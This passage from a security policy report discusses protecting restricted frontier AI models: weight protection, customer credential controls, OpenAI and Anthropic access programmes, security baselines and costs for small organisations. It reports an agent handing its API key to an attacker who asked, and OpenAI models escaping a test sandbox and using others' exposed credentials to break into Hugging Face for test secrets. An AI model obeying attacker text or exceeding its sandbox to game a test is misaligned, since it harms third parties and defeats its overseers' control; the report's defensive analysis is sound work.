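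Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but it does not solve this by itself because a processor has to decrypt the weights to calculate an answer. While they are decrypted, someone who controls the computer can normally read them from its memory. On the host's premises, that includes the host's own administrators.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that neither the rest of the computer nor its owner can read. The developer checks remotely that the processor is genuine and is running the agreed program, then sends the encrypted weights. The processor decrypts them only inside the protected area, and only the model's answers leave it.

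RAND sets three conditions for this to protect a model:

- The key that unlocks the weights must be created inside the protected area and never leave it.
- The area must run only code that someone has audited and signed in advance, and that code must be unable to release the weights or the key.
- The hardware must withstand physical attack.

When RAND was writing in 2024, the versions available for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, did not meet the third condition. This might be tolerable in a developer's own guarded data centre, where few people can touch the machines. On a customer's premises, the third condition matters most, because the people with the best opportunity to open the machines work for the customer.

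In mid-2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights. They thought it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for everyday use. The technology has presumably improved since. But in *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked applying it to weights and other key components fourth in importance in 2026, so they evidently thought developers had more to do. They did not include it or the hardware module described below among the six most cost-effective tasks.

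### A sealed box for weights

The more ambitious proposal is a secure hardware module for weights. Banks and the companies that issue website certificates already use a simpler device, the hardware security module, to guard their most valuable cryptographic keys. It signs documents with a key but has no function for revealing the key, and it is built to resist being broken open. RAND wants a version that holds an entire model. It would run the model to answer questions and allow limited further training, but no command from anyone, including the developer's own staff, could make it release the weights. The developer would load the weights inside its isolated network, and these modules would be the only storage devices allowed to leave.

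A certificate key is a few hundred bytes long, whereas a frontier model takes up terabytes and runs on many chips that constantly exchange data. RAND did not settle how modules would work together quickly enough, how a developer could add more of them when demand rose, or how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights through the training function. It knew of no existing example. *AI Security Priorities* ranks designing and building such a module eighth in importance and treats it as future work. A small organisation considering a restricted model today should not count on having one.

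If the modules worked, they would spare the host the hardest part of the job. It would no longer have to trust every administrator and cleaner with the weights, or keep intelligence agencies out of its network to protect them. An intruder who took over all the host's other computers would still not get the model. RAND considers the modules far more robust than its other measures, mainly because there are few ways to reach the weights and few settings to get wrong.

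The host would still have to control who uses the model. RAND notes that the module does not protect against abuse of its legitimate interface, so a thief with a stolen password could query the model like any approved user. If the module stood in a customer's building with no outside connection, the developer could not see the misuse or cut off the thief. Someone might also carry the module away and use it elsewhere, unless it needed regular permission from the developer to keep working. That would require an outside connection, which some customers want the model on their premises to avoid.

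## What security customers would need

A customer that uses a restricted model through an API has no weights to guard, so it doesn't need armed guards or an isolated network. It has to protect smaller items, such as API keys and lists of software flaws, by keeping thieves away from them altogether or making them useless if stolen. A cap on outgoing data would hardly help. A limit of 10 kilobytes a second would delay the theft of a large model for years, but a thief could still take a 300-kilobyte list of flaws in 30 seconds and an API key at once.

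### Keys, machines and findings

To protect its credentials, a customer needs to know which people, programs and outside services hold a copy of each key. It also has to protect the machines and software that use the keys, because an intruder who controls one of these can send requests from the customer's own system without stealing a key.

AI agents make this harder because they act on text that a stranger may be able to supply. METR's agent gave away its API key when an attacker asked for it. A safer design keeps the key in a gateway that adds it to each request after the request leaves the agent, so the agent has no key to reveal. The gateway then has to check who is making each request. Joanna Chen, security chief at the password manager company Dashlane, similarly advises in IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* that encryption keys, passwords and API tokens should never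 touch AI.

A restricted model's findings need separate protection, because anyone who has saved a list of flaws still has it after the key is cancelled. The customer can share the list only with the people who repair the flaws and keep it out of other AI tools, which may expose it through their suppliers. When intruders broke into Fireworks, a Notion supplier that many Notion users had probably never heard of, they exposed whatever those users had typed into Notion's assistant.

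A customer can't always keep its findings to itself, though, because a flaw in widely used software also endangers other organisations. Anthropic at first had Glasswing partners keep their findings within the programme. In May it began telling them they could share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public under the norms of responsible disclosure, Quartz (2026) reported. Those norms usually give a product's maker time to repair a flaw before anyone publishes it. The change should get more flaws repaired, but it also means that more organisations hold lists of flaws that attackers would want to steal.

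### What OpenAI requires

Daybreak is OpenAI's access programme for security work. Under its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, some models refuse fewer requests for tasks such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as authorised attacks on a customer's own systems. The most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, launched on 5 November 2026, and even Red customers need separate approval to use it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set.

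Individuals can normally apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to have a paid plan and at least one physical security key, and to turn on a setting called Advanced Account Security. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply, a month later than the deadline given in Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*. Yubico has an interest in the rule because it makes such keys and sells them to OpenAI's users at a discount, but the technical case for the rule is strong.

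A physical key contains a secret number that never leaves the device. At login, the website sends a fresh random value, and the key signs it together with the website's address. If a thief lures the user to a fake page, the signature is valid only for the fake address, so the thief can't use it on the real site. Biometric Update distinguishes this from the identity check that OpenAI makes before granting access, which connects an account to a real person. The physical key then protects that account at each login.

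Advanced Account Security also disables passwords and recovery by email or text message, shortens sessions and alerts the user to new logins, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026). OpenAI's support staff can't restore access for a user who loses every key and recovery code. A user left with no qualifying key can also lose Daybreak approval, and then has to verify their identity again and reapply with no guarantee of success. A volunteer who maintains a software project alone would be wise to register a second key.

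OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out separate rules for organisations. OpenAI verifies the business and decides which tier it may use. Red customers must enforce single sign-on, which means staff log in through the organisation's own identity system. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests by default only from internet addresses the customer has registered, so a thief who copies the API key can't use it from anywhere else.

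OpenAI also limits how many API keys can access Daybreak. Daybreak is off until an owner of the customer's account turns it on for a particular project, and each key belongs to one project. The key behind a company's public chatbot therefore doesn't give access to Daybreak. Customers may use Daybreak only for their own security work. OpenAI forbids them to resell it, build it into a product or pass on requests from outsiders, which would give access to people nobody had checked.

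Single sign-on is only as strong as the identity system behind it. OpenAI explains that the customer sets the rules on second factors and permitted devices in that system, and that these rules apply only to people who log in through it. In April OpenAI let organisations attest that their single sign-on resists phishing instead of using Advanced Account Security, but it didn't say that it would check these attestations. OpenAI does verify the required security set-up before granting access to GPT-6 Cyber, though its guides don't describe how.

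The Daybreak guides tell customers to keep credentials secure but don't set a deadline for reporting a stolen one or specify how to store details of the flaws that a model finds. Individual contracts may add such duties, but they aren't public. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* is more explicit about what suppliers must do. A supplier that suffers a breach must notify OpenAI and reduce the risk of another, and must repay some of OpenAI's costs if it caused the breach by breaking the rules. A similar duty to report would make sense for customers of restricted models.

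### What Anthropic requires

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it said each new partner would have to "meet our security requirements" before getting access. It didn't say what the requirements were, or whether it would inspect partners or take their word. Outsiders can't tell whether the requirements are stricter than OpenAI's, and a small software project can't tell from the announcement how far it is from meeting them.

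General security rules of the kind OpenAI publishes tell applicants what to buy, and an attacker learns very little from knowing that customers log in with physical keys. Anthropic might argue that a published list would tell attackers which protections to expect. That would be a fair reason to withhold the details of its monitoring, but not general rules.

### Could an existing baseline do the job?

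A security baseline is the minimum set of protections an organisation must have before others trust it with something. Developers could write their own for restricted models or accept one that many organisations already follow. Five existing baselines are plausible candidates. The British government backs Cyber Essentials. The non-profit Center for Internet Security publishes the CIS Controls, whose first group is meant for organisations with little security expertise. ISO 27001 is an international standard. SOC 2 is a type of audit report designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. NIST, the American standards agency, wrote SP 800-171 to protect sensitive government information held by contractors.

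| Baseline | What it covers | Who checks | API keys | Contractors | Automated agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | Firewalls, secure settings, updates, user access, malicious software | A certification body reviews the organisation's own answers; the "Plus" version adds technical tests | Not specifically | Their accounts, but generally not devices they own | Not specifically |
| CIS Controls, first group | 56 basic measures, including logs, backups and staff training | Usually the organisation itself | Not specifically | A list of suppliers; removal of access when people leave | Not specifically |
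| ISO 27001 | A system for managing security risks, with a reference list of 93 controls | An outside certification body, with regular follow-up audits | Under general controls on passwords and other secrets | Yes, including suppliers and cloud services | Only under general controls on identity and access |
| SOC 2 | Security of a service, and optionally its availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing | An independent accountant | If the organisation's own controls cover them | Yes, as part of managing suppliers | If the organisation's own controls cover them |
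| NIST SP 800-171 | Sensitive US government information; 110 requirements in the 2020 version | The organisation itself, or an outside assessor for some defence contracts | Under general rules on authentication | Yes | Partly: the access rules cover software acting for a user |

The first two are the most realistic for small organisations, and they would deal with much ordinary carelessness. Cyber Essentials requires organisations to use a second factor on cloud services that offer one and to install serious security updates within 14 days. An update rule like that, properly applied, would have closed the hole the LastPass intruders used, if it had covered the employee's home computer. But neither baseline has a rule about where an organisation keeps its API keys or how much a thief can spend with a stolen one.

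ISO 27001 and SOC 2 give an outsider more evidence because an auditor examines the organisation, but the audit may cover only part of it. An organisation chooses which parts its ISO 27001 certificate covers, and it may leave out controls if it can justify doing so. SOC 2 usually covers a service that the organisation sells, so a company could have an excellent report on its payroll software while its researchers use a restricted model from a laptop that no auditor has seen. A developer that accepts either would have to check that the audit covers the team with access to the model.

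NIST SP 800-171 fits best in substance. It requires organisations to control access by people, devices and software that acts on a person's behalf. That last category fairly describes AI agents, although the standard was not written with them in mind. It also requires logs, plans for handling incidents, and protection of systems when staff leave. But it protects documents inside an organisation's own network, and much of it would be irrelevant to a five-person team that has only one API key and a list of flaws to protect.

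None of the five has a specific rule for tying an API key to a network, capping its spending or approving users for individual models. A sensible requirement for a small customer would therefore be one of the first two baselines plus a short list of additions, based partly on the incidents described earlier.

### Seven controls and six incidents

The controls compared below include API keys that are short-lived and tied to a device or network. An ordinary API key works from anywhere until someone cancels it. With short-lived keys, a program proves its identity to a server, which issues a key valid for perhaps an hour, and the program requests a new one when it expires. To tie a key to a network, the developer can refuse requests from unregistered internet addresses, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber. To tie it to a device, the developer can require a signature from a chip in the customer's machine.

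In the table, "prevent" means the control would probably have stopped the misuse, and "shorten" means it would probably have ended the misuse sooner or reduced the loss. "Unclear" means there are too few public facts to judge.

| Control | Unapproved users of Mythos Preview | METR | Firm in Mexico | OpenCode's customers | Cursor, through Fireworks | Vercel, through Context.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
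| Named users, each approved for particular models | Prevent | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Phishing-resistant login | Unclear | No effect | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Short-lived keys tied to a device or network | Unclear | Shorten | Prevent | Shorten | Unclear | Prevent |
| Spending limits | No effect | Shorten | Shorten | Shorten | No effect | No effect |
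| Removal of departed contractors | Unclear | No effect | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No effect |
| Logs that someone reads | Shorten | Shorten | Shorten | Shorten | Unclear | Unclear |
| Prompt reporting | Unclear | No effect | No effect | Shorten | Unclear | Shorten |

These judgements rely on hindsight and incomplete accounts. For instance, the entry for named users in the Mythos case assumes that the contractor's account had no permission to use that model, as the reported guesswork suggests. If so, the missing check was Anthropic's or its contractor's to make, and no customer could have made it.

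Tying keys to a device or network works well against most of these thieves, because they took a credential from one place and used it in another. It works less well when the thief is inside a service that the customer has authorised. A key that works only from OpenCode's addresses still works for an intruder who can send requests from OpenCode's servers, until OpenCode removes them. Fireworks' intruders were also on its own machines, and nobody has said where they used Cursor's key. METR's thief could have kept using the exposed agent even if the key had not worked anywhere else. Short-lived keys have the same weakness, because an intruder who stays inside can collect a new one every hour.

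Spending limits are cruder but much easier to set up, where the developer offers them. The thief who used the Mexican firm's key ran up charges of about $1,700 an hour. A hard limit of $1,800 a month, ten times the firm's normal bill, would have stopped the thief in a little over an hour and saved about $80,000. A spending alert would have worked only if someone had been awake to read it. For METR, a tight limit would have been impractical even if one had been available, because its tests were large.

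A spending limit can also restrict the harm done with an expensive model. At Mythos Preview's list price, $1,800 would not have paid for one attempt at AISI's simulated network using the full token allowance. But it would have paid for a lot of quiet searching through code, so customers would still need to keep thieves out.

Phishing-resistant login, which OpenAI emphasises most for individuals, would not clearly have helped in any of the six cases. The thieves mostly took API keys or tokens, which let them in without a login. The table probably understates the value of this protection, because it lists only successful intrusions, and attacks that fail at the login page seldom make the news. For example, METR's staff received deceptive messages in May, but the attackers apparently failed. Physical security keys are worth requiring, but they don't protect API keys left in a customer's code,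 which are more exposed than its logins.

The public accounts don't establish that a departed contractor was responsible for any of the six. Revoking former staff's access still takes little work if each person has their own credentials. If ten people share one key, the company has to replace it whenever any of them leaves, and it can't tell from its logs who sent a request. Chen wants every use of an AI system to be traceable to a person, because when something goes wrong "no AI agent is going to be held accountable".

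Logs and prompt reporting depend on people more than the other controls do, because somebody has to read the log or act on the warning. A small organisation might do better with one automatic alert sent to two people's phones than with detailed records that nobody has time to read.

### Kale's acceptance test

Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control*, a June opinion article for TechRadar, that admission by the vendor does not make a business ready to use a restricted model. He proposes that the business first run its own acceptance test, with five gates that include who can reach the model, what data it can access and what actions it can take. This is one practitioner's proposal, not an industry standard.

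METR is good evidence for Kale's main claim. Developers trusted it with models that were not on sale, and it still lost a key, though the key only gave access to ordinary models. Kale's test could also be added to OpenAI's procedure for new customers. OpenAI suggests that customers confirm their access works by asking the model to write a working attack on a known flaw. Success shows that the customer can use the model, but it is no evidence that other people can't.

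But Kale draws the line between admission and readiness too sharply for the most restricted models. OpenAI verifies a customer's security set-up before it grants GPT-6 Cyber, and Anthropic makes its unpublished requirements a condition of joining Glasswing. Individuals can lose access to Daybreak if they stop meeting the login rules. Admission in these cases partly tests readiness, and how much that test misses matters more. For example, OpenAI can require a registered internet address, but it can't easily see whether forty people share the computer behind it.

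A business that assesses its own security can also get the wrong answer, so checks on its security controls are much more useful if someone tries to get past them. If METR had been asked who could reach its researcher's agents, it would presumably have said that only people who logged in through Google could. A questionnaire would have missed the broken login, but a colleague who opened the address in a private browser window would have found it in a minute.

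The person who tests whether an organisation is ready for the model should preferably not be the one who wants it. A bank's security team can refuse a request from its programmers, but in a small charity the volunteer who applies for access may also be the only person able to judge whether the charity is ready. The test would also need repeating, because a new employee, tool or server can make the result out of date.

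## Why the burden is heavier for small organisations

Testing an organisation's security properly takes a second person, whom a small charity may not have, and guarding a model day and night takes several more. An organisation needs these people whether it has 20 staff or 20,000, so their pay is a fixed cost. If protections cost a fixed amount F plus an amount v for each employee (for a physical login key, say), an organisation with n employees pays F/n + v per head. The fixed part, F/n, is a thousand times larger for a firm of 20 than for a firm of 20,000.

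### One post, filled day and night

At SL2, the level meant to stop a lone professional hacker, RAND wants qualified security staff to be available at all times. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people. That is 21 per cent of the staff at a firm of 20 and 0.02 per cent at a firm of 20,000. If each person is away for seven weeks a year for holidays, illness or training, the post takes nearly five people, or almost a quarter of the smaller firm.

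RAND's staffing rule for SL3 is two dozen security staff or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is more, so the fixed minimum applies to every company with fewer than 480 people. A start-up of 20 would have to more than double in size to meet it.

These sums apply to a small developer, or to a small host that stores someone else's weights. They are somewhat high for SL2, because they assume that someone is awake at a desk at all times. If being on call is enough, a few people with other duties could take turns.

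The company can also hire a security provider. A provider with 50 clients can split the same round-the-clock post among them, which comes to a little over three hours of work a week for each. The hourly rate is higher, though. The US Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), a scheme for checking contractors' security, bases its cost estimates on $260 an hour for an outside provider and $97 for an experienced IT specialist on the payroll. At those rates, the provider is cheaper than a full-time specialist for any firm that needs less than about 15 hours of work a week. But the provider usually needs access to its clients' systems, so a thief who breaks into it may reach all 50.

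A customer that only has API access has much less to do. It has to restrict its key, set a spending limit, remove access for people who leave and respond to alerts. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long this takes, but if it took two hours a week, that would be 0.25 per cent of the working time of a firm of 20. The firm would still spend a thousand times more time per head than a firm of 20,000 that also spent two hours, but it could easily spare the time.

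The fixed-cost argument is therefore strong for organisations that hold weights and fairly weak for API customers, unless a developer asks them for evidence that only large companies normally have.

### What British firms have in place

The best data on what small firms do comes from Britain. The British technology ministry (DSIT) and the Home Office commissioned the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), for which researchers questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, mostly by telephone, between August and December 2025. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* notes that surveys that leave out the smallest organisations miss the overwhelming majority of businesses and charities. The size bands below are statistical and have no legal force.

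| | Micro (1–9 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| Gave staff security training in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Has a formal security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Reviews the risks from its immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Has an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
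| Had heard of Cyber Essentials | 14% | 25% | 56% | 64% |

Training, policies and supplier reviews are more common in larger firms. Only 43 per cent of micro businesses require a second factor at login, compared with 90 per cent of large ones. Firms between those sizes are the most likely to use outside providers, perhaps because micro firms can't afford them and large firms have their own experts.

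The interviewers asked for whoever was most responsible for security. In micro businesses, only 3 per cent of these people had a specific IT role, and in small businesses the person was most often a general office manager. The proprietor of one micro business had asked family for advice because the grandchildren were interested in computers, but found that they "go too deep". People in this position may be capable of following instructions, but they are unlikely to notice that requests made with their API key are coming from an unexpected country. Money is also a constraint, and one small health and care business said it couldn't just find £18,000 for new computers.

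Few small firms hold the Cyber Essentials certificate, and low awareness may be a bigger reason than cost. Among small businesses, 25 per cent had heard of the scheme and 12 per cent held the certificate, compared with 64 per cent and 35 per cent of large businesses. If every holder recognised the name, about half of the firms that knew of the scheme were certified in both groups. The comparison is rough because DSIT put the awareness question to only half of its sample, which included few large firms. Firms may also hear about the scheme only when a big customer demands certification. Still, the figures suggest that telling small firms about a baseline might help as much as subsidising it.

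The number of certified firms also understates how many have the protections. Across all businesses, 5 per cent hold Cyber Essentials, but 24 per cent report having controls in all five of the areas it covers. Some of the uncertified firms that report these controls would surely fail an inspection, but a developer that required the certificate would still turn away some firms that have the protections.

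DSIT's survey also counts only breaches that organisations noticed and were willing to report. DSIT asked whether firms had a control, not whether it worked. The survey leaves out sole traders and, apart from schools and colleges, public bodies. It has no figures on how firms protect access to AI models. For the closest question, DSIT asked organisations that were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24 per cent of the businesses among them had any security practices for managing AI risks.

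### What breach records add

Unlike surveys, which depend on what firms notice, breach records start from known cases. The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), from the American telecoms company Verizon, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between October 2024 and November 2025. Nearly 100 contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers, supplied the cases. Small and medium-sized businesses account for 7,152 of the breaches, about a third.

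Intruders got into these businesses by exploiting software flaws in 26 per cent of breaches, using stolen credentials in 13 per cent and phishing (sending deceptive messages) in 9 per cent. A supplier or other outside party was involved in 55 per cent, compared with 48 per cent of all breaches. This fits the concern about relying on providers, but the difference is modest and Verizon's count of outside parties covers bought software as well as services.

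Verizon attributes all of the smaller firms' breaches to outsiders with a financial motive. This is hard to believe of small firms in general, because some of their employees must steal data too. The result probably reflects how the contributors came across the cases. The records give a fair idea of how criminals get into small firms, but not of how often they do, because nobody knows how many similar firms were not breached.

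One widely repeated figure has the same weakness. Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds* relays that 96 per cent of known victims of ransomware (software that locks data until the victim pays) were small or medium-sized businesses. Most businesses are small or medium-sized, so the figure alone doesn't show that they are at greater risk. If they made up 99 per cent of all businesses, a large firm would be about four times as likely as a smaller one to be a known victim.

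A better comparison is how often organisations stop an attack once it has started. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* reports that 34 per cent of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped the attack before the criminals encrypted data or began extortion, compared with 46 per cent of those with 3,001 to 5,000. Sophos sells protection against such attacks, and even its smallest group is far bigger than most organisations without security staff. But the direction of the gap fits the fixed-cost argument, and the gap would probably be wider for a firm with ten employees.

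The fixed part of the work is also growing. Verizon found that the typical organisation had 50 per cent more critical flaws to repair in 2025 than the year before, counting only flaws that attackers were known to be using. Organisations fully repaired 26 per cent of them, down from 38 per cent, and the median repair took 43 days. The number of flaws depends more on which products a firm uses than on how many people it employs. Restricted models will probably add to the work, because every flaw that Anthropic's Glasswing partners find and fix becomes an update that users, including small organisations, have to install.

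### What certification costs

The Department of Defense's estimates for its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) are the closest thing to a list of security costs by organisation size. Under CMMC, contractors that handle basic contract information must meet 15 requirements (Level 1). Those that handle more sensitive information must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 (Level 2). A few must also meet 24 more requirements meant to stop highly capable attackers (Level 3).

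| | Small contractor | Larger contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment, per year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2, self-assessment, over three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2, outside assessment, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3, installing the extra protections | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Level 3, maintaining them, per year | $490,000 | $4.12 million |

At Level 1, the small contractor pays more than the larger one in total as well as per employee. The Department assumed nearly the same number of hours for both, but it also assumed the small contractor would pay an outside provider for work that the larger one's own staff would do.

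At Level 2, the outside assessment costs the small contractor only 11 per cent less than the larger one, even though it takes the assessors 120 hours instead of 200. The small contractor's director, who in a firm of 20 probably also finds the customers, spends 126 hours on the first assessment, more than three working weeks. The director of the larger contractor spends 72 hours, with managers and specialists doing more of the work.

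The Level 2 figure comes to about $1,745 per employee per year for a firm of 20, and about $2 for a firm of 20,000. The true gap is smaller, because the estimate is for one computer system. The Department assumed that a small contractor has only one, but a large company may need to certify several. Even so, the large company would have to certify nearly 900 systems to pay as much per employee.

Level 3 is different because its figures include the cost of the protections themselves. At this level, the larger contractor pays about eight times as much as the small one, so much of the cost grows with size. The small contractor still pays more per employee if the larger one has more than about eight times its staff, as many larger contractors do.

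The Department's experts estimated all these figures by multiplying assumed hours by assumed wages, rather than taking them from contractors' bills. They also assumed that everyone would pass at the first attempt. "Small" also covers a wide range of firms. Under American procurement rules the legal limit varies by industry, and in some kinds of manufacturing a firm with more than 1,000 employees still counts as small.

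The figures for Levels 1 and 2 leave out the cost of putting the protections in place. The Department reasoned that contractors should already have paid it, because earlier rules required the same protections. But its inspector general had found that contractors did not consistently follow those rules. A small firm with none of the protections in place would have to pay for them as well as the assessment, so its total cost could be much higher than the figures suggest.

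CMMC protects government documents and does not address access to AI models. A developer that wanted proof of security from an API customer could ask for far less than Level 2 requires. The estimates indicate the burden that customer could face if the developer asked for something close to Level 2.

### When small is safer

Small organisations do have advantages, and the most important is that fewer people have access. If each person with access had an independent 1 per cent chance per year of losing a credential to a thief, the annual chance of at least one loss would be about 5 per cent with five people and over 99 per cent with 500. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the comparison holds for any similar figure. Everyone in a five-person team also knows who has left, whereas a bank may discover months later that a contractor's account still works.

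A large institution can get the same advantage by giving access to only five of its staff. The number of people who can use the model is therefore what matters, not the number on the payroll. A large company that shares a restricted model widely among its engineers may be a riskier customer than a software project with two maintainers.

Small firms usually have simpler systems too, so the Department of Defense's estimates assume that assessing them takes fewer hours. A firm that keeps everything with a big cloud company doesn't have to guard a server room or patch the servers' underlying software, and the cloud company spreads its own fixed costs over a huge number of customers.

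Large organisations have security failures too. Microsoft published 38 terabytes of confidential data by accident, and thieves got into Target's network through its heating contractor. Large companies have more suppliers to check, but in the British survey fewer than half of them review the risks from even their immediate suppliers.

The survey also gives some support to the claim that small firms are safer: 42 per cent of micro businesses noticed a breach or attack, compared with 69 per cent of large ones. These figures measure the risk per organisation, which should matter more than the risk per employee to a developer deciding whom to trust. But most of the incidents were phishing, and a company with 1,000 inboxes receives more deceptive messages than one with five. Large companies also have more people and tools to spot an intruder. DSIT's narrower count, which includes only incidents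 that meet the official definition of a cyber crime, shows a similar gap, with 17 per cent of micro businesses affected and 48 per cent of large ones, but phishing dominates that count too.

So a small team can be a very safe API customer if it sets up a few controls properly. The British figures suggest that many small firms haven't, since more than half of micro businesses don't require a second factor at login. A developer choosing customers can learn more by asking how many people will have access and testing how they log in than by looking at the firm's size.

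### Attacks that don't choose their victims

Many attacks on small firms are opportunistic, according to Verizon analysts quoted in the Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report*. Attackers hit whoever has a leaked password or an unpatched device, and care little about the victim's industry or revenue. This puts small organisations at risk, though they have often assumed that nobody would bother to attack them.

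In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises written by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the models' safeguards, but they were supposed to work in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. Instead of doing the exercises, they broke in to look for secret information that would help them in the test.

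On the way, the models used an account at Modal, a company that rents out computing to developers. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, they got in through a sandbox that a Modal customer had set up with an interface that let anyone on the internet run code in it. Hugging Face said the models ran the whole campaign from this sandbox, preparing their attacks there and sending traffic out through it. OpenAI separately found a few cases in which its models had used credentials that other people had left exposed on public services. The models used one such account to relay traffic and another to store data.

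Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that its platform "wasn't compromised", and nothing in the account contradicts him. The customer made the mistake, and METR made a similar one when it left its agents open to strangers. A cloud provider can secure its own machines and still be unable to stop a customer from publishing a way in, so a small firm can't rely on the provider's security alone.

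Nobody has publicly named the Modal customer. Axios reported that the sandbox was associated with CyberGym, an earlier set of exercises from the same Berkeley group, but Jingxuan He, one of the researchers, said he didn't know who had set it up. It could have belonged to a student or to a large company, so the incident is not evidence that AI agents seek out small firms. But it does show that a victim need not own anything worth stealing, because the models used the unguarded sandbox as a base for attacking someone else.

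Whether automation makes small firms worth attacking for money depends on what an attack costs. Based on AISI's tests, one complete takeover of the simulated network would cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000 at Mythos Preview's list price, if 3 in 10 attempts succeed and every attempt uses its full token allowance. In the British survey, 95 per cent of micro and small businesses that had a breach put the cost of their worst one at £4,000 or less. A victim's loss is not the same as a thief's gain, but these figures suggest that few thieves would pay list price to take over a ten-person firm.

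A thief using a stolen API key pays nothing, however, so almost any victim is worth trying. Cheaper models would have the same effect. Criminals already use AI widely, mostly for familiar methods. Verizon reports that the median attacker it studied had researched or used AI help for 15 different techniques, and that less than 2.5 per cent of the malicious software attackers developed with AI used uncommon techniques. This suggests that basic protections still help somewhat, and that firms without them are exposed. Verizon's data ends in November 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it can't show how much newer models have changed this.

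Approval for a restricted model also makes a small firm a more attractive target. A three-person security consultancy may have little money, but a thief who took over its account could use a model that isn't on public sale. The same three people would then have to defend the firm against attackers who used to be interested only in much larger companies.

### Size limits in law

The US Department of Defense applies the same security requirements to contractors of every size. About 23,500 of the roughly 31,300 firms that win contracts containing its main security clause are small, so exempting small firms would have left out about three-quarters of them. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Department acknowledged that its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) would have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities. It is phasing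 the scheme in over three years, partly to limit that impact (Friedman, 2025, *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements*).

Laws on frontier AI mostly exempt smaller developers. California's SB-53 applies its main duties, including publishing a safety framework, only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 also exempts smaller developers. This is reasonable for paperwork, which is a fixed cost that a start-up can hardly afford. But revenue is a poor measure of what a thief could do with a model. A well-funded start-up may train a dangerous model before it has much revenue, and its weights would be as useful to a criminal group as those of a company with a hundred times its sales.

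These thresholds also apply only to developers, so a developer can still set whatever security conditions it likes for a charity that uses its restricted model. An exempt developer saves the cost of writing a framework, but it faces the same thieves as a covered developer and needs much the same protections. Cloud hosts and investors that deal with it also lose a public document that might have described those protections.

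## Who is admitted to restricted models and what exclusion costs

Developers choose who may use their restricted models, and Anthropic began with some of the largest companies in the world. Anthropic named 11 outside partners when it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, and only one of them, the Linux Foundation, is a non-profit. It offered the partners and more than 40 other organisations up to $100 million in credits for using Claude Mythos Preview, an average of up to about $2 million each if only they shared the credits. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups through the Linux Foundation and the Apache Software Foundation. Individual maintainers could apply for access through another scheme, Claude for Open Source.

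### From fifty partners to open applications

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, choosing them by how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many are companies or non-profits whose code other organisations rely on, and others supply power, water, health care or communications.

This is a sensible way to share out a scarce model, because when the maker of a popular program fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including firms that have never heard of Glasswing. But the test leaves out small software makers almost by definition. If a five-person company sells appointment software to 300 clinics, a break-in could be disastrous for those clinics but affect far fewer than 100 million people.

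Anthropic said the June group came from more than 15 countries but didn't name the countries. According to a Financial Times report cited in Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*, they include India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and eight countries in Europe. The new users reportedly include NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, Samsung and the payment network Swift. Every non-American user Mint names is a large company or an international body, and none of the countries it lists is in Africa or Latin America.

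OpenAI aimed to admit more users from the start. In April it planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams that protect critical software, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber*. It launched Daybreak in May and added the Blue and Red tiers on 10 August, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports.

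Anthropic moved in the same direction on 6 October, when it merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program and opened three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes who can join each.

| Tier | Who may qualify | What it allows | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams at businesses, non-profits, universities and public bodies; smaller security firms; open-source maintainers; researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | A few days |
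| Red Team Access | Companies' and governments' own attack-testing teams; security testing firms; no individuals | The same, plus authorised simulated attacks | Possibly a few weeks |
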